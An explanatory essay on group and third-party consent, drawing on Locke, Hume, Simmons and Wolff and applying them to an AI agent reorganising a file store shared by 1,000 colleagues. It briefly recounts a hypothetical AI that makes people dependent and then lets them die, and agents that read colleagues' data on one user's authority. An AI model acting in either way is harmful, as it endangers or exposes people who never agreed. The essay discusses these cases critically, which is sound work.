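# Consent of groups and third parties to actions that affect many people, including actions by AI

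## What consent does, and why asking everyone is hard

A person who consents to something permits what would otherwise wrong them. An operation would be an assault without the patient's consent, and borrowing something would be theft without the owner's. Most thinking about consent concerns one party asking another, but many actions affect far more people. A dam, a new traffic law or a change to a widely used computer system alters the lives of thousands of people at once, most of whom had no part in the decision.

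If it is wrong to act on one person without consent, it seems no better to act on a thousand people without theirs. A *consent constraint* forbids an action unless everyone it affects has consented. In a group, this gives each member a *veto*, the power to stop a proposal whatever the others want. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone can follow such a rule, or whether it leads either to inaction or to a majority deciding for everybody. Designers of AI systems now face the same question.

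Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by operating other software) to tidy a file store she shares with 1,000 colleagues. The agent would merge duplicate folders, delete old versions and reset the permissions for who can open what. She has the administrator rights to order this. Her colleagues are *third parties*, meaning that the change affects them but they neither ordered it nor will carry it out. Does the agent need their consent, and if so, from how many of them?

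### What consent changes

The philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote of the "moral magic" of consent, its power to turn a wrongful act into a rightful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person permitting another to do a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to an examination has therefore not agreed to an operation. In medicine, the patient must also be able to decide, understand what the doctor proposes and choose freely. The computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives a longer list of conditions for software that acts on people's behalf. Among other things, the person consenting must be paying attention, and the party seeking consent must neither mislead nor dominate them.

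Approval differs from consent because it is an opinion, and people have opinions about many acts they have no standing to permit. A colleague may think the reorganisation is an excellent plan without having given anyone permission to touch her folder. Another may think it foolish but still say "go ahead", and only he has consented. Acquiescence, in the everyday sense of putting up with something because resistance is pointless, is not consent either. Some writers use "consent" for a state of mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the medical requirement includes some outward expression.

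Of the things that resemble consent, voting causes the most trouble. Someone who votes against a proposal and is then subject to it took part in the decision but did not permit what followed. The encyclopedia entry compares voting for a candidate to signing a contract, as consent that a person cannot later take back, whereas a patient can change her mind at any point before surgery begins. That may describe the people who voted for the winner, but not those who voted for the losing side and are equally bound by the result.

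Consent can be *express*, given in words or with a signature, or *tacit*, given through silence or conduct. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm tacitly consents to the blood test. Silence counts as consent only where a convention makes it a way of agreeing. This is why people dispute the term "presumed consent", which is used for policies of taking organs from the dead unless they had registered an objection. Critics call it a fiction because carrying no refusal card is not a recognised way of saying yes. Defenders reply that the phrase means only that the person would have agreed if asked, which is a prediction about the person rather than something the person did. Similarly, a message reading "object by Friday or the change goes ahead" obtains tacit consent, at most, from colleagues who read it and understood that silence would count. John Locke's claim that people consent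 to a government by living under it faces the same difficulty.

A *group* can be said to consent in two different situations. All 1,000 colleagues might each agree, or a staff committee might agree in their name. The second is *collective consent*, which is permission given for the group by some procedure, whatever the members individually think. A committee could vote six to five for the reorganisation even though several hundred employees would have refused it. Its decision may still bind them, but only because they accepted its rules earlier, for instance when they took the job, or because it has authority on other grounds. If neither is true, "the staff consented" means that some people decided for others.

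### Why medicine is the easy case

Medical ethics has the most developed rules of consent, and in its central cases a single patient with no medical training can overrule any number of doctors. For example, a Jehovah's Witness of sound mind may refuse a blood transfusion that everyone else in the room thinks necessary, and the doctors must respect the refusal.

Much of the rule's strength comes from the setting. There is one person to ask, the needle goes only into her arm, and if she refuses, everyone knows to leave her body alone. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the requirement with the proviso "absent severe jeopardy for third parties". The entry also mentions organ waiting lists, where a patient's fully autonomous wish for the next kidney gives her no right to it if others are ahead of her. Her veto over what doctors do to her body gives her no authority over a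 supply that many people need.

Health policy for whole populations largely does not require individual consent. A change to traffic regulations can alter how many people die on the roads, but hardly anyone thinks each citizen must agree to it first. Many people accept a ban on smoking in bars that works partly by stigma, but would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell to make him quit. The entry leaves open whether one of these attitudes is mistaken. It describes the consent requirement as a matter of degree, strongest where an intervention is risky, contested or intimate, or where nobody supervises a practitioner who has interests of his own.

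A graded requirement would help the agent with the file store. Renaming a folder affects people very little, but deleting the only copy of a colleague's work affects that colleague a great deal, so the agent might need consent only from people with something serious to lose. However, someone has to judge how serious each effect is, and the worker who wants the change is badly placed to do so. The right to withdraw is harder to apply here. A patient can leave a clinical trial without ending it, but one colleague cannot leave a merged folder structure while the other 999 keep it. If each of them may withdraw at any time, the permission is never settled.

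### A rule about boundaries for AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed something close to a consent constraint as a minimal ethics for machines, under which a safe system does not cross the boundary of a person's body, mind or property without consent. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of one region from another, in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples include skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Asking before entering a home is a norm of this kind, unlike keeping up with fashion. Critch applies the idea to minds and bank accounts as well as houses. He himself offered respect for boundaries only as a norm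 on which very different civilisations might converge, and said he was not providing a complete solution to AI safety.

Boundaries are attractive because they look easier to locate than human values. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines a boundary as an approximate, directed "Markov blanket", a definition that doesn't depend on what the system inside the boundary wants. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of a system must pass, so anyone who knows the state of the layer learns nothing more about the inside by studying the outside.

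Davidad, the name under which the researcher David Dalrymple writes, hoped to build on this. Chris Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, collected his proposals, including one from 2022 for a "night watchman": a single powerful AI that would guarantee every citizen a baseline of security and do nothing else. Its utility function is a minimum over all citizens. If *b*ᵢ is the extent to which citizen *i* suffers boundary violations, and one sets aside a second term for access to natural resources, then

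U = −max(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ).

The best possible score is zero, when nobody's boundary is violated at all.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue by Lakin and davidad (2024), davidad considers a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Cutting through the skin plainly crosses the patient's boundary, so an AI that simply protected boundaries would stop the operation, and the patient and surgeon could do nothing about it. They need a "boundary protocol", a way for a person to open their own boundary for a purpose. Davidad credited the idea to Critch and thought it strictly better than his own version if it could be made to work, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics, which left the scheme without a formal definition of consent.

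The surgeon has one patient, so a protocol that let the patient open her own boundary would be enough. It would not settle what to do when a single act crosses many people's boundaries and some of them say no. Where every option violates someone, the night watchman's formula picks the option whose worst violation is mildest. A grave violation of one person therefore counts the same as an equally grave violation of five hundred, and a slight violation of everybody ranks above a somewhat larger violation of one. This is a defensible way to rank harms, but an odd one for a theory of consent, because it ignores whether anyone gave permission. Lakin, replying to comments on his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), wondered whether hard cases would call for minimising *net* violations, but backed away from the idea because it came so close to utilitarianism, the view that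 the right act is the one with the best total consequences.

Shared goods fit the scheme badly. Lakin suggested that clean air and clean water would probably need a separate specification, since no individual's boundary obviously contains them, and davidad agreed. Critch extends his norm to a whole planet, writing that alien civilisations should obtain humanity's consent "in some fashion" before visiting. A consent constraint has to settle how eight billion people would give that consent.

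### What software models of consent assume

The same gap appears in work on consent in software agents. In Singh's example, an agent posts a photograph of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice has agreed, but the agent should make sure that her friends consent too. Singh generalises this to a full consent constraint, under which, ideally, everyone whom an action adversely affects, or might adversely affect, must agree to it.

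*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) models consent in a form that a program can compute. Before acting, the agent looks up who owns the resource its action would use or affect. If the agent is the owner, or already has the owner's authorisation, it goes ahead. Otherwise it states its goal and negotiates terms with the owner. If they agree, the consent becomes active; if not, the action remains prohibited. Active consent ends when the agent honours or violates it, when it expires unused, or when either side withdraws. The paper applies the model to an incident in which Facebook allegedly stored biometric data from users' photographs without consent while offering to suggest who was in them. The model flags a violation because permission to scan a photograph in order to suggest a name did not lift the ban on storing the data.

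The model handles two parties well, but it assumes, "for simplicity", that exactly one agent has sovereignty over each resource. That assumption fails for Singh's group photograph and for the file store. If the look-up instead returned a list of owners and the agent negotiated with each, a single failed negotiation would block the action. The procedure would then be a *unanimity rule*, under which a proposal passes only if everyone agrees. The owners may also set conditions that conflict. If one colleague agrees on condition that old versions are kept for a year and another on condition that they are deleted at once, both have consented, but no plan can meet both conditions.

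More recent papers on AI agents show how easily one person's permission can be mistaken for everyone's. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), about an agent that people connect to their own accounts and tools, describes "asymmetric consent", in which one user authorises the agent to read a shared workspace or team calendar, and it can then combine the messages and schedules of colleagues who never agreed. The agent may stay within that user's formal permissions. Technical access checks do not solve this problem. According to *Anumati* (2026), authentication between agents establishes whether one may call on another's service, but not whether it may keep the results or pass them on. In the file store, the administrator password shows only that the worker is able to give the order. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the delegating user's consent does not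 settle whether an action that affects someone else is morally legitimate.

### A thousand answers

Suppose, then, that the agent does ask all 1,000 colleagues, and that the plan is a good one. Each colleague agrees with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one chance in 23,000. With 100 colleagues it would be about 0.37, and with ten about 0.90. On average ten of the thousand refuse, and one is enough. For unanimity to be as likely as not, each colleague would have to agree with probability 0.9993, a level of support that few proposals of any kind enjoy.

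Assuming that people decide independently is a simplification that affects the result. If everyone in the office follows the advice of one trusted engineer, they will all say yes or no together, and the chance of full agreement could be as high as 0.99. If there is always some employee with a special reason to object, the chance is zero, even though average support has not changed. People in real groups also talk to each other, which may win over a doubter or lead to a better plan. It may also teach someone that they can charge for their signature.

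The chance of getting consent also depends on how the agent treats silence. If it needs an express yes, a colleague who is on holiday and doesn't reply blocks the plan, just as an opponent would. If it counts silence as agreement, and only one in ten of those who dislike the plan replies, the chance that no objection arrives rises to about 0.37. The increase comes from people who would have refused if the agent had asked them directly.

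This is the first feared outcome, *paralysis*. Under a unanimity rule, almost nothing that affects many people can happen, however useful or widely supported, so the *status quo*, the existing state of affairs, continues by default. In the office, 990 people go without a better file store because ten object. The obvious remedy is to require fewer votes, but that leads to the second feared outcome, *majority rule*. If 501 votes suffice, the plan is almost certain to pass even if each colleague has only a 0.6 probability of agreeing, and around 400 people see their files rearranged after they said no. Their votes gave them no power to refuse. A threshold in between, such as 90 per cent, reduces both problems but removes neither. Only a threshold of 1,000 prevents the agent from acting on someone who has refused, and it lets any one person stop everyone else.

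The figure of 1,000 was an assumption, and it may be too low, because the files may also contain letters from clients and records of job applicants, who have something at stake too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the recipient of an email, the audience of a post, and the holder of an account changed through another service among the people an agent affects, and concludes that finding and notifying them all is a real engineering problem. The agent may not know in advance whom it will reach. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one request can set off many smaller actions, with retries and fallbacks that expose data to new parties. It calls for group consent and negotiation protocols when an agent acts for several people, and leaves open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders.

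If everyone affected by an action had to consent to it, the list of people to ask would be absurdly long. A reader of Lakin and davidad's dialogue asked whether the carbon dioxide in a person's breath violates other people's boundaries and, if not, how much of a toxin would. The same reader thought that the boundaries of property and of communities vary too much with law and custom to be found just by observing the world. The definition of consent suggests one limit, which is to ask only the people an action would *wrong* if they didn't consent. Many effects wrong nobody. For example, a baker who opens a shop takes customers from the baker across the street but doesn't need that baker's permission. But this limit depends on a prior account of what people have a right to, so people who dispute that account will also disagree about whom to ask.

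Medicine has a natural default, since a doctor who leaves an unwilling patient alone does her no wrong, but the file store has no such default. If its present settings let any employee open the personnel records, leaving them unchanged exposes people who never agreed to that. If each colleague may veto a change to the settings, it is hard to see why each may not also veto leaving them as they are. A comment on Lakin's compilation describes an AI that runs the whole economy until people can no longer manage without it, then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed no boundary. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but this does not cover cases where there was no promise. In those cases, a consent constraint on acts alone protects whatever arrangement already exists and the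 people it suits, while one that also covers omissions can leave the agent with nothing it may do.

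## Arguments about whether living in a country counts as consent

Governments act on millions of people without asking each of them. Anyone who accepts a consent constraint must therefore either condemn almost everything governments do or show that the people affected have already agreed. The best-known argument that they have agreed is that people tacitly consent by staying in the country where they live. Nearly everyone does stay, so if staying is tacit consent, a state has its residents' permission without needing to ask.

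The idea that living in a country counts as consent goes back at least to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates refuses to escape from prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) identifies four arguments in the dialogue, including that Socrates' long residence in Athens committed him to obeying its laws. John Locke developed the idea into a full account of *political authority*, a right to rule that gives subjects a duty to obey.

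### Locke's argument

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the premise that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under political power without their own consent. This premise rules out any right to rule by birth. The royalist Robert Filmer had derived the absolute power of kings from the power of fathers. Locke answered that parents have authority over children only until the children can guide themselves (Dietrich, 2014, *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*). If no adult is born a subject, political authority must have another source.

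Locke traces political authority to the founding of a community. Any number of people may form one, he argues, if each of them consents. Those who decline can't stop the others and have no complaint, because they keep the liberty they had before. This argument works well for settlers in open country, but less well if the new state would surround the farm of someone who refused to join.

Once the community exists, it has to make decisions. Locke thought unanimous agreement was "next to impossible", because illness and business keep some people away from assemblies and those who attend have different opinions and interests. He therefore held that each founder, by joining, agrees to accept what the majority decides, unless the founders expressly chose to require more than a majority. On this view, a member who loses a vote has still consented to the procedure. Locke added that a promise to obey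 only the decrees one likes would be no promise at all. His reasoning shows that the members need some rule short of unanimity, but not that it must be a bare majority. To support majority rule in particular, he compared the community to a physical body, which moves where the greater force carries it.

Locke insisted that no father can bind his children by any agreement, so each new adult is as free as the state's founders were. Unless these adults also consented, the state would run out of subjects once the founders' generation died. Locke answered that people consent one at a time as they come of age, and that this goes unnoticed because they don't do it together. In his view, anyone who owns land in the territory, lodges there for a week or merely travels on the highway tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they do so. Heirs to land take it on the terms the founders accepted when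 they put it under the community's jurisdiction. Tacit consent ends when the person gives up the land and leaves, and it doesn't make anyone a member of the community. Even a foreigner who lives a whole life under a government must obey it without becoming a member, whereas an express promise makes a person a member permanently.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, suggests that Locke relied on residence because he needed unanimity. Locke thought a government was legitimate only if all its citizens had consented, so a single refusal could have made it illegitimate. Every citizen lives in the country, but so do the subjects of every tyranny, who would then count as consenting too. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that personal consent hardly mattered to Locke, and that people were obliged to obey because of the quality of the government. Simmons disagrees.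 A promise to help a friend commit murder doesn't bind, and a promise to give him half one's income does, but the duty to pay comes from the promise, not from the decency of paying. In the same way, consent might be necessary for political authority without being enough. This makes Locke consistent, but it doesn't show that residents have consented to anything.

### Hume's sleeping passenger

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought that hardly any government had it. Almost all, he wrote, began in conquest or usurpation, and even in the English revolution of 1688, by his count, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. He also denied that living in a country shows consent to its government, because a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has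 no free choice to leave. He compared this to saying that a man freely consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

Hume's example of the ship combines two objections, which call for different remedies. The first is that leaving is too difficult, so the peasant and the passenger have no real choice. The second is that people who stay don't mean anything by it. Hume says that tacit consent is possible only where a person imagines that the matter depends on his choice, and that people born under an established government generally believe they owe it allegiance by birth. A rich merchant who speaks four languages could leave tomorrow, but the second objection still applies to her if it has never crossed her mind that staying might be an agreement. A public announcement that staying counts as consent would help in her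 case. A labourer who has read Locke may know exactly what officials take his staying to mean but be unable to afford the passage, and cheap emigration would help him.

Hume's example of a usurper supports the objection about meaning. The usurper banishes the lawful prince and controls the country so tightly for ten or twelve years that nobody even murmurs. The people detest him and rejoice when the prince returns. They lived in the country under both rulers, so if residence were consent, they would have consented equally to both.

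Hume also doubted that consent would explain much even if everyone gave it. If subjects must obey because they promised to, one can ask why they must keep promises. Hume answered that society couldn't survive otherwise. It couldn't survive without obedience to government either, so he saw nothing to gain from deriving one duty from the other. Dietrich replies that a person's interest in having a government is a reason to agree to one, but does not by itself create an obligation. In his view, Hume showed only that existing states fail the test of consent, not that the test is wrong. Dietrich accepts that most people therefore have no duty to obey the law just because it is the law.

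### When silence counts

Silence can plainly be consent in some settings. In Simmons's example, the chairman of a board announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. As long as they were all awake and heard him, the members have agreed and must turn up on Tuesday. Simmons gives five conditions for silence to have this effect:

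1. The person knows that the situation calls for consent or refusal.
2. There is a definite, reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

Conditions 1 to 3 exclude silence that comes from a misunderstanding, and conditions 4 and 5 exclude silence that comes from inability or fear. Board members' silence would not count as consent if they could object only by performing a back handspring, or if the chairman were also the local magistrate and imprisoned anyone who objected. But a member who kept quiet because she was nervous, or wanted a lift to the station, would still have consented.

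Residence does badly on all five conditions. No official tells young people reaching adulthood that they are about to accept or refuse a government, and few of them think of it that way. There is no set period for objecting, so if a woman spends three years saving up to emigrate, nothing in the practice settles whether she consented during those years. Her only way of objecting is to leave, which takes money and another country willing to admit her, and she may lose her job and be separated from her family. *Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) quotes later work in which Simmons adds that all states make much the same core demands, so nobody can escape them by moving. An immigrant who studies a country's laws before settling there comes much closer to meeting the conditions, and Hume himself called this the truest tacit consent of its kind.

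Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that merely "imply" it. Someone who tells his friends it would be foolish to refuse a government's authority shows that he would agree if asked, but he hasn't agreed. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having consented to them, because playing on any other terms would be unfair. Locke's travellers and lodgers are most like the baseball player. If they owe obedience, they owe it out of fairness or gratitude.

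### The window washer

The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argued that even if a state met all five conditions, silence would not be enough to show consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes her version of the boardroom example, in which a window washer swings in, proposes the Tuesday meeting and asks for objections. The members' silence doesn't commit them to anything, because he has no standing to make them choose between objecting and attending. Similarly, a government that tells people to obey or leave assumes that it already has the right to set terms for the territory, which is the right that tacit consent was supposed to establish.

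One reply in the encyclopedia's entry is that the objection would defeat express consent as well, since saying yes to a person with no right to rule a territory doesn't give that person the right. This reply seems hasty, because people are bound by what they say no matter who asked them, but are bound by their silence only if someone was entitled to make it count as agreement. If a board member told the window washer that she would come on Tuesday, she would have made him a promise, although she couldn't have made one for her colleagues.

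Locke has a better reply, because he assumed a prior founding. The founders put themselves and their land under the community, so the community, not a stranger, sets terms for their heirs and for newcomers. Tacit consent then renews an authority that already exists. This answers Brilmayer wherever such a founding took place, but Hume's history suggests that it rarely did. Locke anticipated this objection, replying that governments are older than written records, and that we don't conclude that Xerxes's soldiers were never children just because we hear little of them before they joined the army. He also offered Rome and Venice as real examples. But missing records are no evidence that a founding happened, and the argument works only if the founding covered all the land. If a conqueror seized a family's fields, the family never put them under the community, and later residents have no agreement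 to renew.

The encyclopedia's entry also describes how people might found a government by staying silent. In the chaos of a society without government, a persuasive speaker proposes one and invites people to object without fear. Since nobody has authority yet, perhaps anyone may make the proposal. Tacit consent could then create a government as well as renew one, though only for the people who heard the speaker.

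### Defences of residence

Hume's objection that leaving is too hard is weaker than it looks. People buy insurance because they fear being without medical care, and soldiers promise to lay down their arms to save their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such agreements still bind. It also suggests that Hume's ship example gets some of its force from the kidnapping, whereas few people would say that a state wrongs a child merely by having jurisdiction where she is born. So a terrible alternative doesn't always void consent. How the alternative came about and who takes advantage of it seem to matter more. Puryear reports that by 2010 Simmons was putting the objection in roughly those terms. Simmons wrote that consent a person gives only for lack of options typically doesn't bind, especially if others removed the options to get it.

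Puryear answers that few residents of liberal democracies stay only because they lack other options. He borrows another of Locke's examples, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and is glad to stay. The man stays voluntarily even though he couldn't leave. Puryear thinks most Americans are like this man, and guesses that less than ten per cent of people in the United States would leave if they could. Even if he is right, ten per cent of American adults is more than 20 million people. Puryear can accept this, because he claims only that the state has authority over most residents, but governing that many people without their consent would violate a consent constraint. The man in the room can also enjoy the company without accepting the rules of whoever locked the door, and Puryear says he is claiming only that people willingly remain.

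To show that staying in a country counts as consent, Puryear has to deal with Hume's objection about meaning. Puryear recalls walking into a port terminal in Barbados past a sign saying that entry counted as consent to a search. He meant only to reach the streets of Bridgetown, yet he had clearly consented. He also describes a party at which the host announces that anyone who stays past ten agrees to pay towards the cleaning. A guest who hears this, then loses track of time and stays past ten, owes the money. Puryear concludes that consent doesn't require an intention to consent, only that people know, or should know, what their conduct counts as. Travellers know that they submit to a foreign country's laws by entering it, so they should realise that they do the same at home by staying.

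The examples are persuasive about intention, but both involve an explicit notice from someone entitled to control the premises, so they resemble the chairman's announcement rather than the window washer's. The point about travellers doesn't solve this problem. A tourist in France can know that the police will enforce French law on her without thinking she gave them permission. Someone who believes she owes her own country allegiance by birth also knows that its laws apply to her.

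Another defence appeals to fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Locke may have reasoned that a resident benefits from public order and knows it depends on others obeying the law, so she should realise that they will take her staying as a commitment to do her part. The entry compares her to a board member who keeps quiet when a new meeting date is proposed, only to avoid angering his girlfriend, a fellow member. The others may still hold him to the new date even though he never thought about consent.

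If this defence succeeds, it probably does so by replacing consent with fairness. Whether fairness can justify political obligation is also disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts Robert Nozick's story of a neighbourhood whose residents take turns entertaining each other over a public address system. You have listened for 138 days when your turn comes, and it seems that you may decline. In a contrasting case, a neighbour refuses to help dig a well and later draws water from it. He owes a share because he chose to take the benefit. Police protection and national defence are more like the broadcasts, since people receive them whether they want them or not. George Klosko argues that benefits as vital as physical safety create a duty even when people have not chosen to receive them. Critics reply that the duty then comes from the importance of safety,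 not from fair play. An argument that any sensible resident must be committed also removes the freedom to refuse on personal grounds, which is what attracted people to consent theory.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as claiming only that residence creates a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. On this reading, express consent comes chiefly from seeking to vote. This preserves the right to refuse, but it does not guarantee that everyone has consented, since a resident who clearly says no has probably rebutted the presumption.

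David Estlund instead proposes that a refusal to consent is void when refusing would be wrong. Suppose a flight attendant starts giving sensible orders after a plane crash, and the rescue will work only if nearly everyone follows them. It would be wrong for a passenger to refuse, so in Estlund's view her refusal has no effect and she is under the attendant's authority as if she had agreed. He calls this "normative consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the passenger's will plays any part in it. A void refusal might leave her having neither consented nor refused, with only the duty to help, if any, that she already had.

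For residence to count as consent, Dietrich says, a state would have to ask its citizens formally or announce that it will treat staying as approval. It would also have to let them emigrate, secede, or live without a government in some part of the territory. He imagines a socialist in such a state who wants to found a socialist republic but finds nobody to join him. The socialist can emigrate, live among the anarchists, or move to a new vegan republic, but he prefers to stay where he is. Dietrich says that the socialist has consented, despite disliking the system, because no one is obliged to join him. This is a believable case of tacit consent, but it depends on exit options that Dietrich admits raise intricate problems. For example, a region that secedes takes with it the people who voted to stay.

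### A notice for the shared file store

Dietrich's two requirements, notice and a way out, also apply to the office worker and her shared file store. If she has her AI agent send the "object by Friday" message, the first problem is that her administrator password doesn't give her a chairman's authority to set that deadline. The notice should come from someone whose power to set such deadlines the staff have already accepted, perhaps in their contracts or through a staff committee. Otherwise the agent needs express consent from each colleague.

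The notice would go to every colleague by name and say at the top that silence will count as permission. It would list what the agent will do to that person's own files, including which versions it will delete and who will be able to open the rest. The agent would also need some sign that each colleague had read it, because someone who never opens the message does not consent by staying silent, just as a board member who sleeps through the chairman's question does not. Silence from the clients and job applicants whose letters are in the files would not count as permission either, unless they receive a notice too.

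The deadline should be a stated day and hour, far enough ahead for people to look through their folders, and the agent should change nothing before then. Replying "no" should be enough to object, without a form or a reason. Nobody should be penalized at work or lose access to the store for objecting.

Objecting must also have an effect. If the agent can leave an objector's folders alone, it should do so and carry on with the rest, much as Locke's founders went ahead without those who declined to join. Some changes, such as a single set of permissions for the whole store, cannot be split up, so one objection has to stop them. Colleagues who can avoid such a change only by resigning are in the same position as Hume's passenger.

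A notice like this would also bring in more objections. With only one in ten of the plan's opponents replying, the chance of hearing no objection was about 0.37. If a clearer notice and an easier reply raise that share to one in two, the chance falls to

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or about one in 150. If everyone who dislikes the plan replies, the odds are no better than if the agent had asked each colleague directly. The better the notice is at turning silence into consent, the more likely it is that somebody will object.

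## Philosophical anarchism and the replies to it

If staying in a country is not consent, very few people have consented to the government they live under. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons looks for other acts that might count as consent and finds few. Citizens rarely take oaths of allegiance, and the state often threatens those who decline. Most voters vote freely, but voting can't be the source of the duty to obey the law, because everyone assumes that citizens had that duty before the election and that nonvoters have it too. So if only consent gives a state authority over a person, existing states have authority over hardly anyone. *Philosophical anarchism* is the view that no existing state has political authority, or that none could.

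Philosophical anarchists say that most people have no duty to obey the law as such. That duty would be *content-independent*, meaning a duty to do something because it was commanded, whatever the merits of the command. People have a duty not to murder each other whether or not the law forbids it. But the law also forbids some harmless acts and requires others that morality leaves optional. In those cases, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the only moral reason to comply would be a duty to obey the law as such.

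Philosophical anarchists make two main arguments about consent. Robert Paul Wolff argues that obedience conflicts with each person's duty to judge for herself, and that consenting to obey doesn't remove the conflict. A. John Simmons and Leslie Green argue that consent would be enough to create a duty to obey, but that states haven't obtained it.

### Wolff's duty to judge for oneself

Wolff recalls in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that he promised a class at Columbia University he would solve the problem of how a free person can owe obedience to a state. Halfway through the semester he had to admit that he had no solution, and he later decided that none existed.

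Wolff distinguishes authority from power. An armed robber has power over his victim, but a victim who hands over his wallet doesn't think the robber has a right to it. Wolff uses "obey" in a strict sense, to mean doing what someone says because he says it. Adults can choose and reason, so he thinks they must take responsibility for their actions by learning the facts, weighing them and making the final decision themselves. He calls this autonomy. An autonomous person can learn from others by following their arguments, as a mathematician follows a colleague's proof, but she can't settle a moral question by taking someone's word for it, the way readers accept an explorer's account of a distant country.

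An autonomous person may still do as she is told. On a sinking ship, she may follow the captain's orders because confusion would lead to deaths. She would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and everyone else was following them, so she isn't recognising the captain's authority. If the duty to be autonomous always applies, nobody may obey in the strict sense, and no state can have a right to obedience, however well it governs.

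Critics have mostly attacked the weight Wolff gives to this duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Horton finds it highly implausible that autonomy overrides every other value. Promises and contracts also limit a person's later choices, so Wolff seems committed to rejecting them too. Because of this problem, even Simmons called the argument a "failed attempt". Wolff concedes that it can be reasonable to defer to a doctor. *Authority Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism*, a more recent article, denies that justice always overrides conflicting demands such as respect for autonomy. If no value has automatic priority, Wolff can't assume that autonomy overrides the others, but his opponents can't dismiss it either. Obeying a law one disagrees with might be right even if something of moral value is lost.

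### Unanimity, majorities and lots

Wolff's treatment of decision rules is useful even to someone who thinks he overrates autonomy. He asks whether a person who accepts a rule's results still governs herself. Only *unanimous direct democracy* meets this test. Every member votes on every law, and a law passes only if all of them agree, so nobody is subject to a law she didn't choose. A member may still dislike some of the results. For example, if a community agrees unanimously on principles for arbitrating economic disputes, a member who later loses a case must accept the ruling because she voted for those principles.

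Wolff thinks such a community can last under either of two conditions. Its members may share a religious or secular ideal so absorbing that they agree on all major questions, as in some nineteenth-century utopian communities and Israeli kibbutzim. Or they may be self-interested people who each believe they gain more by cooperating, even with the compromises unanimity requires, than by leaving. His example is businessmen who compete fiercely but all support the rules of the market. He admits this second case is imperfect, because calculating one's advantage differs from committing to a principle.

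Both conditions are about what people actually want, so philosophical argument can't establish how often they hold. It can show that a claim to authority fails, for instance because it relies on consent nobody gave, but not how many of the office worker's 1,000 colleagues would agree to her plan if asked. Wolff gives examples without figures, and says consensus eventually breaks down, though sometimes only after many years. He calls unanimity a limiting case of a solution, because it works only where the conflicts that politics is meant to settle don't arise.

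Electing representatives does little to preserve voters' autonomy, because few representatives vote exactly as instructed. If an election involves four issues with three, four, two and three possible positions, there are 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations of positions, but voters choose from a handful of candidates. Wolff regards this as a technical problem and proposes a voting machine attached to every television set. He considers disagreement the harder problem.

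Under majority rule, the winners are in the same position as citizens under unanimity, but the losers must submit to a law they rejected. Defenders of majority rule say that it keeps the peace and serves the general welfare. Wolff replies that these may be good reasons to cooperate, but the same reasons could support a well-run monarchy. He takes more seriously Locke's idea that the founders all promised to accept majority decisions. Wolff agrees that such a promise would bind them and make the state legitimate, but they would have given up their autonomy in exchange, and he calls the result "voluntary slavery". The founders could also have promised to obey a king, or a new dictator chosen by lot each day, so the promise gives no special support to majority rule.

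This is hard to reconcile with his arbitration example. The member who loses her case also has to obey a decision she didn't make, because of a principle she voted for. A citizen who voted for majority rule, believing it the right way to settle disputes, could argue that she is in the same position when she is outvoted. Wolff could answer that arbitrators apply principles the member accepts, whereas a majority may pass anything. But the two cases would then differ only in degree, according to how much each person left open when she agreed.

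Drawing lots might seem fairer to the losers than majority rule, because people who know they are in a minority have no chance of winning a vote. If each citizen wrote a preferred law on a slip of paper and an official drew one at random, a law that 30 per cent of citizens prefer would have a 30 per cent chance. Citizens with popular views would still have a better chance of getting the law they want, but Wolff thinks the lottery comes closer to equal chances than majority rule does.

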